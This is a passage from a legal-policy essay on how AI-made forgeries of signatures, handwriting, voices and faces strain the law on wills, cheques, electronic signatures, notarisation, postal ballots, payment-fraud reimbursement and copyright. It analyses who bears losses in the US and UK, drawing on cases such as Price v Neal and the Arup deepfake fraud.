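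A form can lose its other functions too. CALI's casebook chapter *Bargain or Gift?* reprints law professor Melvin Eisenberg's account of the wax seal. Sealing once required hot wax and an object that identified its owner. Later a printed "L.S." was enough, and few people who signed knew what it meant. By 1982, about two-thirds of American states had changed the rule that a seal made a promise binding.

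### A statute against lying witnesses

The English Parliament passed the *Statute of Frauds* in 1677 to stop frauds upheld by "Perjury and Subornation of Perjury", meaning bribed or coached witnesses. A plaintiff could invent an oral promise and pay someone to swear to it, and the defendant could not testify to deny it because courts then barred parties from testifying in their own cases. According to Open Casebook's *More About Formalism*, the statute required written evidence for several kinds of transaction, including six classes of contract.

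Requiring a signed writing made sense because a forged document was harder to produce than a lying witness. With a language model and a copied signature, the document may now be easier to produce. The damage is limited, however, because defendants can now testify that they never signed, and a plaintiff who has a signed writing must still prove the contract.

English courts had also stopped requiring handwriting before generative AI arrived. The surviving part of the 1677 Statute of Frauds covers guarantees, and in *Golden Ocean v Salgaocar* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that a chain of emails ending in a typed name could satisfy it. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), which concerned a land contract under a later statute, a judge accepted as a signature a name that the email program had added automatically. To forge such a contract, someone needs access to an email account or a convincing fake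 email, and the best evidence against them will be the records of the companies that carried the messages.

### When the signer is dead

A will takes effect only after the testator (the person who made it) has died and can no longer confirm that it is genuine. The Wills Act 1837, which still applies in England and Wales, requires a written will that the testator signs or acknowledges before two witnesses, who then sign it. Hirsch (2014), in *Formalizing Gratuitous and Contractual Transfers*, describes the writing and the witnesses as substitutes for the testator's testimony. He also cites Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson, who wrote in 1941 that such requirements are also meant to protect a weak or dying person from pressure.

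Witnesses can make a will more expensive to forge. If each wanted £6,000 to lie, like the bystander at the roundabout, two would cost £12,000. But a will remains valid after its witnesses die, so a forger can name two dead neighbours and copy their signatures too, which takes little extra effort when signatures are easy to imitate.

Courts traditionally presume that a will in the right form was properly made, so most estates go through without a hearing (Hall, Cockburn and colleagues, 2025, *Risks, Benefits, Opportunities, and Electronic Formalities in the Law of Wills*). If someone alleges forgery in England, the person relying on the will must usually prove it genuine on the balance of probabilities, according to Stewarts' *Forgery, fraud and a fight over the estate*.

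The price of a forgery probably never deterred many people from stealing a large estate. Suppose a nephew forges a will to get a £400,000 house, faces a one in five chance of being caught, and would count a conviction as a loss of £500,000. The deterrence condition gives (0.8 × £400,000) − (0.2 × £500,000), or £220,000, so the forgery is profitable whether the fake costs £6,000 or £50. Software lets the nephew forge the will himself, whereas he used to lack the skill and had to find a forger, who might do the job badly, confess or blackmail him.

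The best protection against forgery is to settle a will's authenticity before the testator dies. Hirsch lists four American states (Alaska, Arkansas, North Dakota and Ohio) that allow people to prove their wills in court during their lifetimes, when they can tell the judge that the document is theirs. Many other states let people deposit a will with the court, much as Romans left theirs with the Vestal Virgins. Late Roman law cancelled a will that had not taken effect within ten years, which stopped anyone from producing a very old one. A similar time limit today would reduce forgery but would also defeat the wishes of people who forgot to renew their wills.

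### Wills without witnesses

The rule for holographic wills, which testators write by hand and sign without witnesses, depends most on handwriting being hard to copy. Hirsch counted 27 American states that accepted them in 2014. In *Estate of Black* (1982) the California Supreme Court explained that the state's statute prevented fraud through the "recognized difficulty of forging an entire handwritten instrument".

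A forger can practise a signature until it looks right, but a whole page gives him hundreds of chances to slip into his own handwriting. The length of a handwritten text therefore gave some of the protection against forgery that witnesses provide. Handwriting generators remove that safeguard because they can produce a page almost as easily as a line, and a plotter holding a real pen can write it out in ink. An examiner may still notice that the pen pressure is unnaturally even.

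Hirsch expected examiners to have little handwriting to compare with a will, because people who type and text leave few samples. The shortage hampers forgers less, because a forger needs only enough writing to make a plausible copy, while an examiner needs enough to know how much the person's writing normally varied.

North Carolina also requires that a handwritten will be found among the testator's valuable papers, in a secure place such as a safe-deposit box, or with someone the testator asked to keep it (*Holographic Wills*, 2019). This would stop a stranger, but a carer or relative with a key could plant a forgery among the papers, and people close to the testator have the most to gain.

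Abolishing holographic wills would affect few estates. The same article cites a study of one Pennsylvania county in which about 145 of 10,000 estates included one. But some of the people who wrote them may have had no time or money for a lawyer, and without the handwritten will their estates would have passed under an older will or the state's default rules. Keeping these wills but requiring supporting evidence after a serious challenge would hurt fewer of these people.

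AI can also write a will at a testator's request. Peters (2026), in *Generated Wills and Responsible AI Use in Estate Law*, proposes that wills written wholly with AI should disclose this, include the prompt and carry a list of risks signed by the testator. The signed list serves what Fuller called the cautionary function. The prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forger can invent a prompt too.

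### One forged cheque

Cheque law assumes that some forgeries will succeed. Its loss allocation rule determines who pays when one does, whether or not anyone could have detected the forgery.

The rule goes back to *Price v Neal* (1762). A man named Lee forged Sutton's signature on two bills of exchange, which were written orders for Price to pay money. Price paid both, and later sued Neal, who had received the money in good faith. Lee was hanged for forgery, according to Quimbee's *Price v. Neal*, so he could not repay anyone. Lord Mansfield decided that Price should bear the loss. Woodward's *The Law of Quasi Contracts* quotes Neal's lawyer, who argued that Price should have satisfied himself that Sutton had really drawn the bill. Price was better placed to check this than Neal, who had no particular reason to know Sutton's handwriting.

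Judges worried that people might falsely deny a genuine signature. *The Doctrine of Price v. Neal* (Aigler, 1926) describes a case in which the court refused to hear witnesses who did not believe that a signature was genuine, partly "because a man might with design write contrary to his usual method". The court responded to this early form of the liar's dividend by making the payment final.

American states now apply the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute, with small variations. Suppose a forger makes four cheques for $4,000 on a roofing firm's account at First Bank, with a generated copy of the owner's signature, and deposits them in an account at Second Bank. On 1 March, First Bank sends a statement listing the first cheque. The owner does not open it until 20 May, when he reports all four.

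| Cheque paid on | Who bears the $4,000 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | First Bank | The customer did not authorise it |
| 10 March | First Bank | The owner still had time to check the statement |
| 10 April | Roofing firm | Same forger, more than 30 days after the statement |
| 10 May | Roofing firm | Same forger, more than 30 days after the statement |

Section 4-401 lets a bank charge a customer's account only for cheques the customer authorised, so First Bank initially owes the firm $16,000. It normally cannot recover the money from Second Bank, which took the cheques in good faith, because the code keeps the rule in *Price v Neal*.

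Section 4-406, which the New Hampshire General Court's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* reproduces, then moves half the loss to the firm for failing to read its statement. The code allows the customer at most 30 days to report a forgery before it bears the loss on later cheques by the same forger. The firm would also bear the loss on the first two cheques if the bank proved that a prompt report would have prevented it. If the bank was also careless in paying the April and May cheques, the two share that loss according to fault. After a year, the customer can no longer contest a forged signature, even if the bank was careless, under the version in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018).

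Under section 3-406, the firm could lose its claim to all $16,000 if the owner had left blank cheques and a signature stamp in an unlocked van and this substantially contributed to the forgery. If the bank was careless too, a jury might put 70 per cent of the fault on the firm, which would then bear $11,200 of the loss.

The quality of the forged signature hardly affects who pays. First Bank would owe the same $8,000 for the first two cheques even if the signature had been a scrawl. American banks stopped looking at most signatures long before AI, and under the code a bank that processes cheques by machine need not examine each one if its procedures are in line with normal banking practice.

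Easy imitation can still cause problems in some cases. The 30-day rule for repeated forgeries applies only when the same person commits them, so it will shift less of the loss to customers if many different people copy the same signature. It is also unclear what counts as carelessness. A judge would be unlikely to blame a business for publishing a signed letter today, but might do so if it became widely known that a forger could empty an account with one image of a signature.

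The customer's claim of forgery also has to be true. When a customer denies a signature, the code presumes it is genuine, but the bank must prove that it is if the customer produces evidence to the contrary. Better forgeries make a false denial more believable. The bank's best response is usually to show where the money went.

### What happens when the losses grow

If forgery became ten times as common, cheque law would still decide who pays, but cheques would become more expensive or harder to use. Suppose one cheque in 10,000 is forged and each forgery costs the bank $2,000, an average of 20 cents a cheque. If forgeries become five times as common, the average rises to $1, and the bank should be willing to spend up to 80 cents a cheque on a safeguard that restores the old rate.

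Many banks offer a fraud-prevention service called positive pay. A business sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank stops any that do not match. Banks can also use the service to shift fraud losses to customers who decline it. In *Cincinnati Insurance v Wachovia* (2010), a customer had declined positive pay, and a thief altered the payee on a cheque for about $154,000. A federal court in Minnesota enforced a clause in the account agreement that made the customer bear the loss. That seems fair when a company has turned down a cheap safeguard, but a small business may not have understood what it was giving up.

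Banks may also stop offering a service. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted more than 680,000 reports of possible cheque fraud in 2022, nearly double the 2021 figure, and linked the increase to mail theft. Thieves who wash the payee and amount off a stolen cheque keep the real signature, so they do not need AI. In March 2025 a presidential order required federal agencies to stop issuing most paper cheques by the end of September. People without bank accounts bear much of the burden of such changes.

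The incentives work because a bank handles millions of cheques, can spread its losses and can buy better safeguards. When a will is forged, the loss usually falls on the rightful heirs, who may not have known that a will existed and could have done nothing to prevent the forgery.

### Signing electronically

The look of an electronic signature rarely matters in law. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which Hall and colleagues report that 49 states have adopted, adds a rule for deciding whose signature it is. A signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and a party may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked.

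In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California employer relied on an arbitration agreement signed electronically in an employee's name. The employee did not remember signing it, and the court refused to enforce it because the company's manager had not explained how she knew the signature was his. A record of the login, the time and a code sent to his phone might have been enough.

An AI copy of a handwritten signature does not help a forger create such a record. He needs the victim's email account, phone or password, which a cloned voice may help him get. A husband who knows his wife's password does not need a cloned voice, and the login record will point to her.

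The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 gives the strongest legal effect to qualified electronic signatures, which are equivalent to handwritten ones throughout the EU. The signer has two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside certified hardware, which uses it to sign a hash of the document. A certificate connects the public key with the signer's name. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but a forger cannot use earlier signatures to make a new one.

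The weaker point is the identity check that a provider must make before issuing the certificate, either face to face or in a way that gives equivalent assurance. In 2022 Martin Tschirsich of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, fooled six video identification services with readily available software and watercolour paint. The German agency for digital health then told health insurers to stop using video identification. An impostor who gets through the check once can sign anything in the victim's name, and each signature will be technically valid.

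The cryptography behind digital signatures can also fail. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found a flaw in how the chips generated their keys. The flaw put more than half the country's population at risk at once, whereas a forged handwritten signature affects one person.

EU law also allocates some of the loss. If a qualified provider breaches its duties, courts presume it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. This gives the provider a reason to improve its identity checks as deepfakes get better, much as First Bank has a reason to buy better safeguards.

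The Law Commission of England and Wales recommended in 2025 allowing electronic wills to be as valid as paper ones. Kingsley Napley (2025), a law firm, expects fraudsters to look for new opportunities if that happens, but thinks a system with conclusive proof of identity could remove some doubt. A qualified signature would protect a will much better than a scanned one, although it would not show whether a relative was pressuring the testator.

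### Notaries, in the room and on screen

When someone signs a deed or power of attorney, the notary's main job is to check the signer's identity. American notaries usually have little training and rely on a driving licence or passport. Impostors fooled notaries with fake licences long before AI, but they had to walk into the office and risk being recognised or filmed.

Remote notarisation takes place by video. The Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model for many state laws, generally requires at least two different kinds of identity proofing when the notary has no personal knowledge of the signer and no witness who can vouch for them. The notary typically inspects an identity document and has the signer answer questions drawn from their credit history. An impostor could use generated images to pass the inspection and stolen personal data to answer the questions. The notary must also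 keep a recording of the session for at least ten years. If an impostor uses a false face, the recording itself will still be authentic, which may mislead a court at first, but it also gives the victim's expert something to examine.

Lauren Albrecht, who runs a title company in Florida, told local reporters in 2024 that she had asked the supposed owner of a vacant lot to join a video call. An AI-generated woman appeared but did not respond to her questions, so Albrecht stopped the sale. Later fakes may be able to hold a conversation.

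If such a fraud succeeds, American courts generally treat the forged deed as void, so the owner keeps the land and the buyer or lender loses the money unless a title insurer pays. In England, the Land Registry may compensate people for losses caused by a mistake in the register. The notary usually pays little. California, for instance, requires a notary to carry a bond of only $15,000. Making remote notarisation companies liable for more of the loss would give them a stronger reason to spend on identity checks.

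### Signatures on postal ballots

About thirty American states compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file. The comparison is difficult. In a 2001 study by Moshe Kam and colleagues, laypeople accepted about 6.5 per cent of forged signatures and rejected 26 per cent of genuine ones, while professional document examiners accepted 0.5 per cent and rejected 7 per cent.

Election officials could not reject genuine ballots at those rates without causing an uproar, and they are usually much more lenient. In the 2020 election they rejected 0.8 per cent of returned postal ballots, about a third of them for mismatched signatures, according to the US Election Assistance Commission. In a county with 100,000 postal ballots, that would be roughly 260 rejected for mismatched signatures. If ten of the 100,000 were forged and officials caught every one, about 250 genuine voters would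 also have their ballots rejected. Many states let those voters confirm their identity so that their ballots are counted.

Georgia officials audited 15,118 envelopes from Cobb County after the same election and found no fraudulent ballots. The auditors also relied on comparing signatures, so they could have missed a very good forgery, and the audit took place before today's image generators existed. It therefore cannot show how well officials would detect AI-generated signatures.

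AI makes signatures easier to copy, but it does not help a forger steal mail ballots. To cast a thousand false votes, he must intercept a thousand envelopes, and some of the real voters will notice that their ballots never arrived or will try to vote themselves.

Stricter matching could therefore do more harm than the forgeries. It would also affect voters unequally, since Washington's state auditor found that officials there rejected Black voters' ballots in 2020 at four times the rate for white voters.

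Some states use identification numbers instead. Texas began requiring them on postal ballots in 2021, and officials rejected about 12 per cent of postal ballots in the March 2022 primary, many because voters had left the number out or given one that did not match their registration. The rate fell to about 2.7 per cent that November, as voters and officials got used to the new form, but was still more than three times the 2020 national rejection rate for all causes.

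## Who bears the loss when a faked voice or face moves money?

Few payments carry a signature any more. A father sends money because his daughter rings and asks for it, and an accounts clerk sends it because the finance director says on a video call that it's urgent. Both rely on recognising the person, which was a good check when very few people could pass for her or him.

### The checks that payment systems inherited

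Recognising a caller and seeing a colleague's face are habits that no payment law ever required. Calling back on a known number was also a habit, though many companies have since written it into their procedures. Banks have automated two other checks. In a voiceprint check, software compares a caller's voice with a stored numerical description of the customer's voice. In a selfie check, software compares a live picture from an applicant's phone with the photograph on an identity card, so the bank can open an account without meeting the applicant.

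Calling back is the most robust of these checks because it tests who answers a particular phone, and copying a voice does not give a fraudster that phone. The others test only how someone sounds or looks.

Automated voice and face checks have both failed in practice. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice, and a BBC reporter did the same at two other British banks in 2024. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2023 that their attacks beat voice authentication systems up to 99 per cent of the time within six tries. These tests targeted the testers' own accounts or laboratory systems, so they are weak evidence of how often thieves succeed. But Hong Kong police said in early 2024 that criminals had used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past facial recognition by imitating the people pictured on stolen identity cards.

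### From Arup to Fideuram

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several familiar colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

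Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, and the figures on screen barely interacted with the employee. Later schemes seem to have been more flexible. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men over the theft of about $129 million from companies around the world. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment alleges that they emailed accounting staff in a chief executive's name, held phone or video calls on which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes his image, and then told the employee to contact a lawyer, whom they also impersonated. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's call. The men were arrested in Spain and Britain between June and September, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged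 With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the extradition requests as pending.

Fraudsters also impersonated a lawyer to steal from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, then a call in the cloned voice of a partner at a prominent law firm. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and recovered more than half of the money, but about €36 million was still missing in September.

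In both schemes the fraudsters supplied the person who confirmed the request, so the confirmation was no evidence that the request was real. A call to the law firm's published switchboard would probably have ended either fraud.

Checking a new account by phone before paying it costs little. If a company pays 500 new accounts a year and each check takes £8 of staff time, the checks cost £4,000 a year. British chief executive frauds cost an average of just over £28,000 each in 2025, so the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such fraud every seven years. It is harder to get a junior employee to ring the chief executive after he has apparently demanded secrecy.

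### How much of the loss is due to AI?

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money himself. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, gives these APP fraud totals for 2025.

| What the fraudster pretends | Cases | Losses | Change in losses from 2024 | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be the police or the victim's bank | 6,016 | £55.5m | −18% | 80% |
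| To be another organisation, such as a utility | 18,435 | £36.9m | −1% | 80% |
| To be the victim's chief executive or another senior official | 197 | £5.6m | −53% | 20% |
| To offer a real investment | 14,893 | £221.5m | +40% | 48% |

The three kinds of impersonation in the table cost £98 million, about 17 per cent of all APP losses. Each fell to its lowest number of cases on record just as cloning became cheap. UK Finance credits public warnings for the fall in police and bank impersonation. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the remaining cases involved a cloned voice. The figures also exclude fraud on companies that bank outside the UK. Arup's loss in Hong Kong was several times what British customers lost to chief executive fraud in all of 2025.

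The decline may not last. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that total APP losses rose 22 per cent in the first half of 2026. Investment scams can also use deepfakes, such as one of a celebrity recommending a fund.

The FBI's internet crime centre logged 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion, or about 4 per cent, according to PPC Land. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, since victims who never realise that a voice was cloned will not mention AI. But iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts $632 million of it under investment scams, some of which may have used AI only to write messages or invent a profile. The amount that Americans lost to cloned voices and faces could therefore be well below or well above $893 million.

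### American law asks who sent the payment

In the United States, who bears the loss depends mainly on who gave the instruction. Regulation E, which implements a 1978 statute on electronic transfers, protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, which someone else initiates without the consumer's authority. Carelessness does not raise the limit on a customer's loss, but late reporting can. A customer who reports the loss of a card or code within two business days of learning of it bears at most $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and a customer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

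Under Regulation E, a customer gets no refund if a cloned voice persuades her to send money herself, because the transfer is authorised. If the voice instead poses as her bank and persuades her to read out a passcode, and the thief then sends the money, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank must refund nearly all of it.

This distinction made sense when the typical fraud was a stolen cash card. It also fitted the reasoning of *Price v Neal*, since a mother is better placed than her bank to recognise her daughter's voice. Cloning undermines that reason because a cloned voice can fool the mother, while the bank can see that the receiving account was opened last week and is emptied every evening.

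Banks sometimes refund authorised payments anyway. Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network owned by several large American banks, has required its members to refund victims of some scams in which the fraudster poses as an institution such as a bank. Victims of a scam that clones a relative's voice or face are less likely to qualify. Bank wires fall outside Regulation E, but in January 2025 a federal judge in New York let the state pursue a claim that the underlying statute covers part of a consumer's online wire. That question went to an appeals court.

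Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs business wires. If an impostor tricks an employee with authority to make payments into sending one, the company bears the loss, however convincing the imitation was. The company can try to recover from the bank that received the money, but that bank may generally rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name does not match. A federal appeals court applied that rule in *Studco v. 1st Advantage* in 2025 and overturned an award of more than $550,000 to a company that had paid a fake supplier.

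### What makes a security procedure reasonable?

Article 4A has a different rule for cases where a fraudster impersonates the customer to the bank. The customer still bears the loss if the customer and bank had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. The judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable by looking at the customer's size and payment habits, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

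Courts applying this test have ruled both for and against banks. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court found the bank's procedure unreasonable after thieves took more than $500,000 from a construction company, partly because the bank had ignored its own system's warnings. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another court held the customer responsible for a $440,000 loss because the customer had turned down the bank's offer to require two employees to approve each wire.

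Article 4A has always provided that comparing signatures is not by itself a security procedure. Amendments drafted in 2022 apply the same rule to checking that an order came from a known email address or phone number. They also list sounds, biometrics and callbacks among the devices a procedure may use, so a voiceprint can count. After the attacks on British banks, it is doubtful that a voiceprint alone is reasonable for a large wire. But the test depends partly on what other banks do, so a judge may find a weak check reasonable if most banks still use it.

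A customer can escape the loss by proving that the thief got the information he needed from neither the customer's staff nor a source the customer controlled. That exception suits stolen passwords, but a thief may copy a managing director's voice from a podcast on the company's own website. A bank could argue that the company controlled the source, and the company would answer that publishing an interview is not the same as leaking a password. The company's view seems fairer, but the wording could also support the bank's.

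### Britain makes the banks pay

English common law starts from much the same position. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a woman into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and the UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no duty to refuse instructions that she herself had given.

Since 7 October 2024, a regulatory scheme has overridden that result for many payments. A bank must reimburse a customer who was tricked into paying, and it then recovers half from the bank that received the money. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that the scheme replaced a voluntary code. The scheme covers individuals, small charities and the smallest businesses that claim within 13 months, for payments of up to £85,000 between British accounts at different institutions. The bank may deduct £100 and, as The Independent reports, need not pay a customer who was grossly negligent. Neither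 limit applies to a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

The scheme allocates losses, so nobody has to prove that the voice was synthetic. It treats a daughter's cloned voice, a skilled mimic and a typed message the same way.

In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher hears what sounds like her daughter crying on the phone and sends £5,000 from her banking app to an account at another bank. By the time she reports it that evening, the money has gone. The table compares her case with three variations, each also involving £5,000.

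| What happens | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned daughter persuades her to send the payment | She loses £5,000, unless her bank chooses to refund it | She loses £100 at most, and each bank pays £2,450 |
| A cloned bank employee gets her passcode, and the thief sends the payment | Her bank pays all but about $50 | Her bank pays all but £35 at most, unless she was grossly negligent |
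| A cloned daughter persuades her to pay an account abroad | She loses £5,000 | She loses £5,000, unless her bank chooses to refund it |
| A cloned director persuades a clerk at a large company to pay | The company loses £5,000 | The company loses £5,000 |

If the teacher counts as vulnerable, each British bank pays £2,500 in the first case and she loses nothing. The last two rows show the limits of British protection.

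### Has reimbursement worked?

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which runs the refund scheme, reports that in the scheme's first 18 months victims got back 88 per cent of the money they had lost to scams it covers. Banks settled 82 per cent of claims within five business days and rejected 3 per cent because the customer had taken too little care. The low rejection rate is some evidence against critics' prediction that guaranteed refunds would make customers reckless, though it also depends partly on how strict the banks are.

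An independent review for the Payment Systems Regulator estimates that the policy cut losses by £73 million a year and brought a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after banks' extra costs. The firms with the worst fraud levels beforehand improved most. The regulator takes this as a sign that the incentives work. That may be right, since a bank that pays half of each loss has a reason to close accounts that collect stolen money, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve the following year anyway.

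Frontier Economics warns that its review covers only the first year and cannot measure long-running scams. UK Finance raises the same problem with romance and investment fraud, which victims may not notice for months.

Fraudsters may also be moving to payments the scheme does not cover. In UK Finance's annual figures, losses through international payments rose 40 per cent to £69.6 million in 2025, and the number of scam payments within a single bank more than tripled. The consumer group Which? (2026) points out that mandatory reimbursement covers neither type of payment. The jump in same-bank payments is so steep that a change in reporting may explain part of it.

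The regulator promised to consult before the end of 2026 on applying the scheme more consistently. The government plans to merge it into another body, but EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026) reports that the regulator keeps its powers until Parliament acts.

### Rules against the impersonation itself

Two American agencies have targeted the impostor instead. One, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled unanimously in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls. Callers therefore need the recipient's prior express consent, according to the law firm Steptoe. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful.

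The ruling applies no matter whose voice the software copies or whether the caller lies, so a breach is easy to prove. But the caller is hard to find. The FCC fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls under a separate law on false caller identification, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Penalties on phone companies may deter more, since the companies are easy to find and have money.

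The ruling has also become less secure since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 statute. A judge could decide that a voice generated live, in conversation, is not "artificial". The robocall changes that the law firm Kelley Drye described in 2026 concern other matters, such as how people withdraw consent.

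The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule in 2024 that forbids posing as a government body or a business. According to the FTC, violators may have to refund consumers and pay up to $53,088 per violation. The rule covers a scammer who impersonates a bank employee and probably one who poses as a lawyer, but not one who impersonates the victim's daughter, because she is neither a business nor an official.

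A further FTC proposal would have extended the rule to impersonation of individuals and could have exposed companies to liability when fraudsters used their AI tools, Legal Dive reported in 2024. The FTC does not appear to have adopted it. In March 2026, FTC staff were still teaching that the rule covers impersonation of government and business, according to the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Enforcing the Impersonation Rule to Protect Consumers from Scams* (2026).

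Fraud law already covers a caller who pretends to be someone's daughter, so a wider rule would mainly have made it easier for the FTC to recover money. Heavier penalties would do little to deter a caller abroad who doesn't expect to be found.

### What replaces a failing check, and who cannot use it

Which? advises people to verify a request through contact details they already trust. Almost anyone with a phone can do this, but it fails if the fraudster has taken over the number. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), from the fraud prevention service Cifas, reports a growing threat from SIM swaps, in which a criminal moves a victim's number to another phone. Ringing back also fails to confirm a real emergency if, for example, a daughter has crashed her car and lost her phone. A family can agree on a password in advance, but a relative with dementia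 may forget it or tell it to the caller.

Delay is another safeguard, and since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day. The delay helps most by countering the urgency that nearly all these frauds depend on. Staff who question the customer during the hold may learn little, since criminals sometimes coach victims to lie to their own bank, according to Lloyds Bank (2026). A hold on a legitimate payment can also make a customer miss a deadline on a house purchase.

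Banks increasingly have customers confirm access to their own accounts through an app on a registered phone instead of by voiceprint. A fraudster cannot copy the phone's cryptographic key from a recording, but the method excludes people without a smartphone and is risky for someone whose controlling partner knows the passcode.

Selfie checks are harder to replace. Reading the chip in a passport defeats a forged picture of the document, but about one in seven residents of England and Wales had no passport in the 2021 census. The bank must also still check that the applicant's face matches the passport. Requiring a closer match would reject more impostors, but also more genuine applicants whose photographs are old. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-matching programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces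 were Asian or African American than when they were white. A single threshold would therefore leave some groups easier to impersonate.

A branch visit solves most of these problems for people who live near a branch. A housebound customer with no smartphone may have relied on her voice because it was the one thing she could always present. If her bank stops accepting it, she may have to prove her identity with her date of birth and old addresses, which criminals can buy.

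## Why does copyright leave voices and styles free to imitate?

A singer or voice actor earns a living from her voice, so someone who copies it can take work from her without fooling anybody. United States copyright covers songs, scripts and recordings but not the voice itself, partly because a voice is not a recorded work and partly because Congress chose to let people imitate one another's recordings.

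### What a fixed copy proves

Federal copyright begins only when an author records a work in a lasting form, a requirement called fixation. Loren explains in *Fixation as Notice in Copyright Law* that a copy must be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for "more than transitory duration". A voicemail message meets this test, but an improvised solo doesn't unless someone records it. Federal law leaves unfixed works to the states, and California, for example, protects them.

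In *Copyright as a Rule of Evidence* (2003), the law professor Douglas Lichtman argues that copyright's requirement that a work be recorded is mainly useful for keeping out disputes that courts would struggle to decide. The requirement hardly encourages authors to record their work, since recording is easy and they have good reasons to do it anyway. Meeting it is also a poor sign that an author cares about copyright, because even a shopping list qualifies.

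Copyright in a professor's unrecorded lecture would protect his words but not his ideas. If he had given the lecture many times, a court would have to reconstruct his words from people's memories, and the vaguer the memories, the closer his claim would come to covering the ideas. A fixed copy shows what the author is claiming and attaches a date to it.

Lichtman explains other doctrines in the same way. Four students who compile directories of Chicago's Asian restaurants will produce much the same list whether or not they copy, so a judge can learn almost nothing about copying from the similarity. Copyright therefore excludes such uncreative work. Courts also refuse protection when there are only a few ways to express an idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a court declined to protect sweepstakes rules even though a rival had published nearly identical ones.

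Lichtman admits that the fixation rule serves this purpose badly, because the copy need not survive. An author who writes something down in 1980 and loses the only copy in 1981 can still sue over it in 1990. He thinks the law should either demand more, such as reasonable efforts to keep one copy, or drop the requirement.

### Drafts made afterwards

Lichtman was concerned with missing evidence, but people have always been able to fake evidence too. In 2011 Jayme Gordon, a Massachusetts artist, sued DreamWorks, claiming that its film *Kung Fu Panda* copied his characters. He had seen a trailer for the film in 2008, then revised his old panda drawings and renamed them. He offered to settle for $12 million. DreamWorks discovered that he had traced some of the pandas from a *Lion King* colouring book, and in 2016 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and perjury. By then the company had spent about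 $3 million on its defence.

Gordon needed some drawing skill and a book to trace from, and he was caught because of the book. An image generator could now draw him pandas that match no published source. A language model can also take a finished novel and produce an outline, rough drafts and an email to a friend that appear to predate it. Drafts used to be good evidence of authorship because writers produced them in the course of their work, and faking a convincing set took nearly as much work as writing the book.

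Defendants can also benefit from a false date. A songwriter who creates a similar tune independently does not infringe, so one who did copy has a reason to backdate a demo to before the song he copied. In both cases the fixed copy still shows what its owner is claiming, but its date is only as reliable as the records that support it.

This matters most for unpublished work, such as a script that a writer says she sent to a studio. Published work usually has a date that outsiders can confirm. Registering a work with the US Copyright Office also helps, because the office keeps a copy and knows when it arrived, but many owners register only when they want to sue. Registration does little to show who wrote the work. Craig Wright, whose forged documents the High Court later exposed, registered Bitcoin's founding paper in his name in 2019, and the office explained that it does not investigate whether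 such claims are true.

A fixed copy also no longer shows that a person wrote the work. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose substantial AI-generated material, but it depends mainly on their honesty.

Language models also make similarity weaker evidence of copying. Two novelists who have never read each other's work may ask the same chatbot for a plot and get similar answers. On Lichtman's reasoning, courts should be slower to infer copying from shared features, and authors without dated records will have more trouble proving their claims.

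### A permission to sound like someone else

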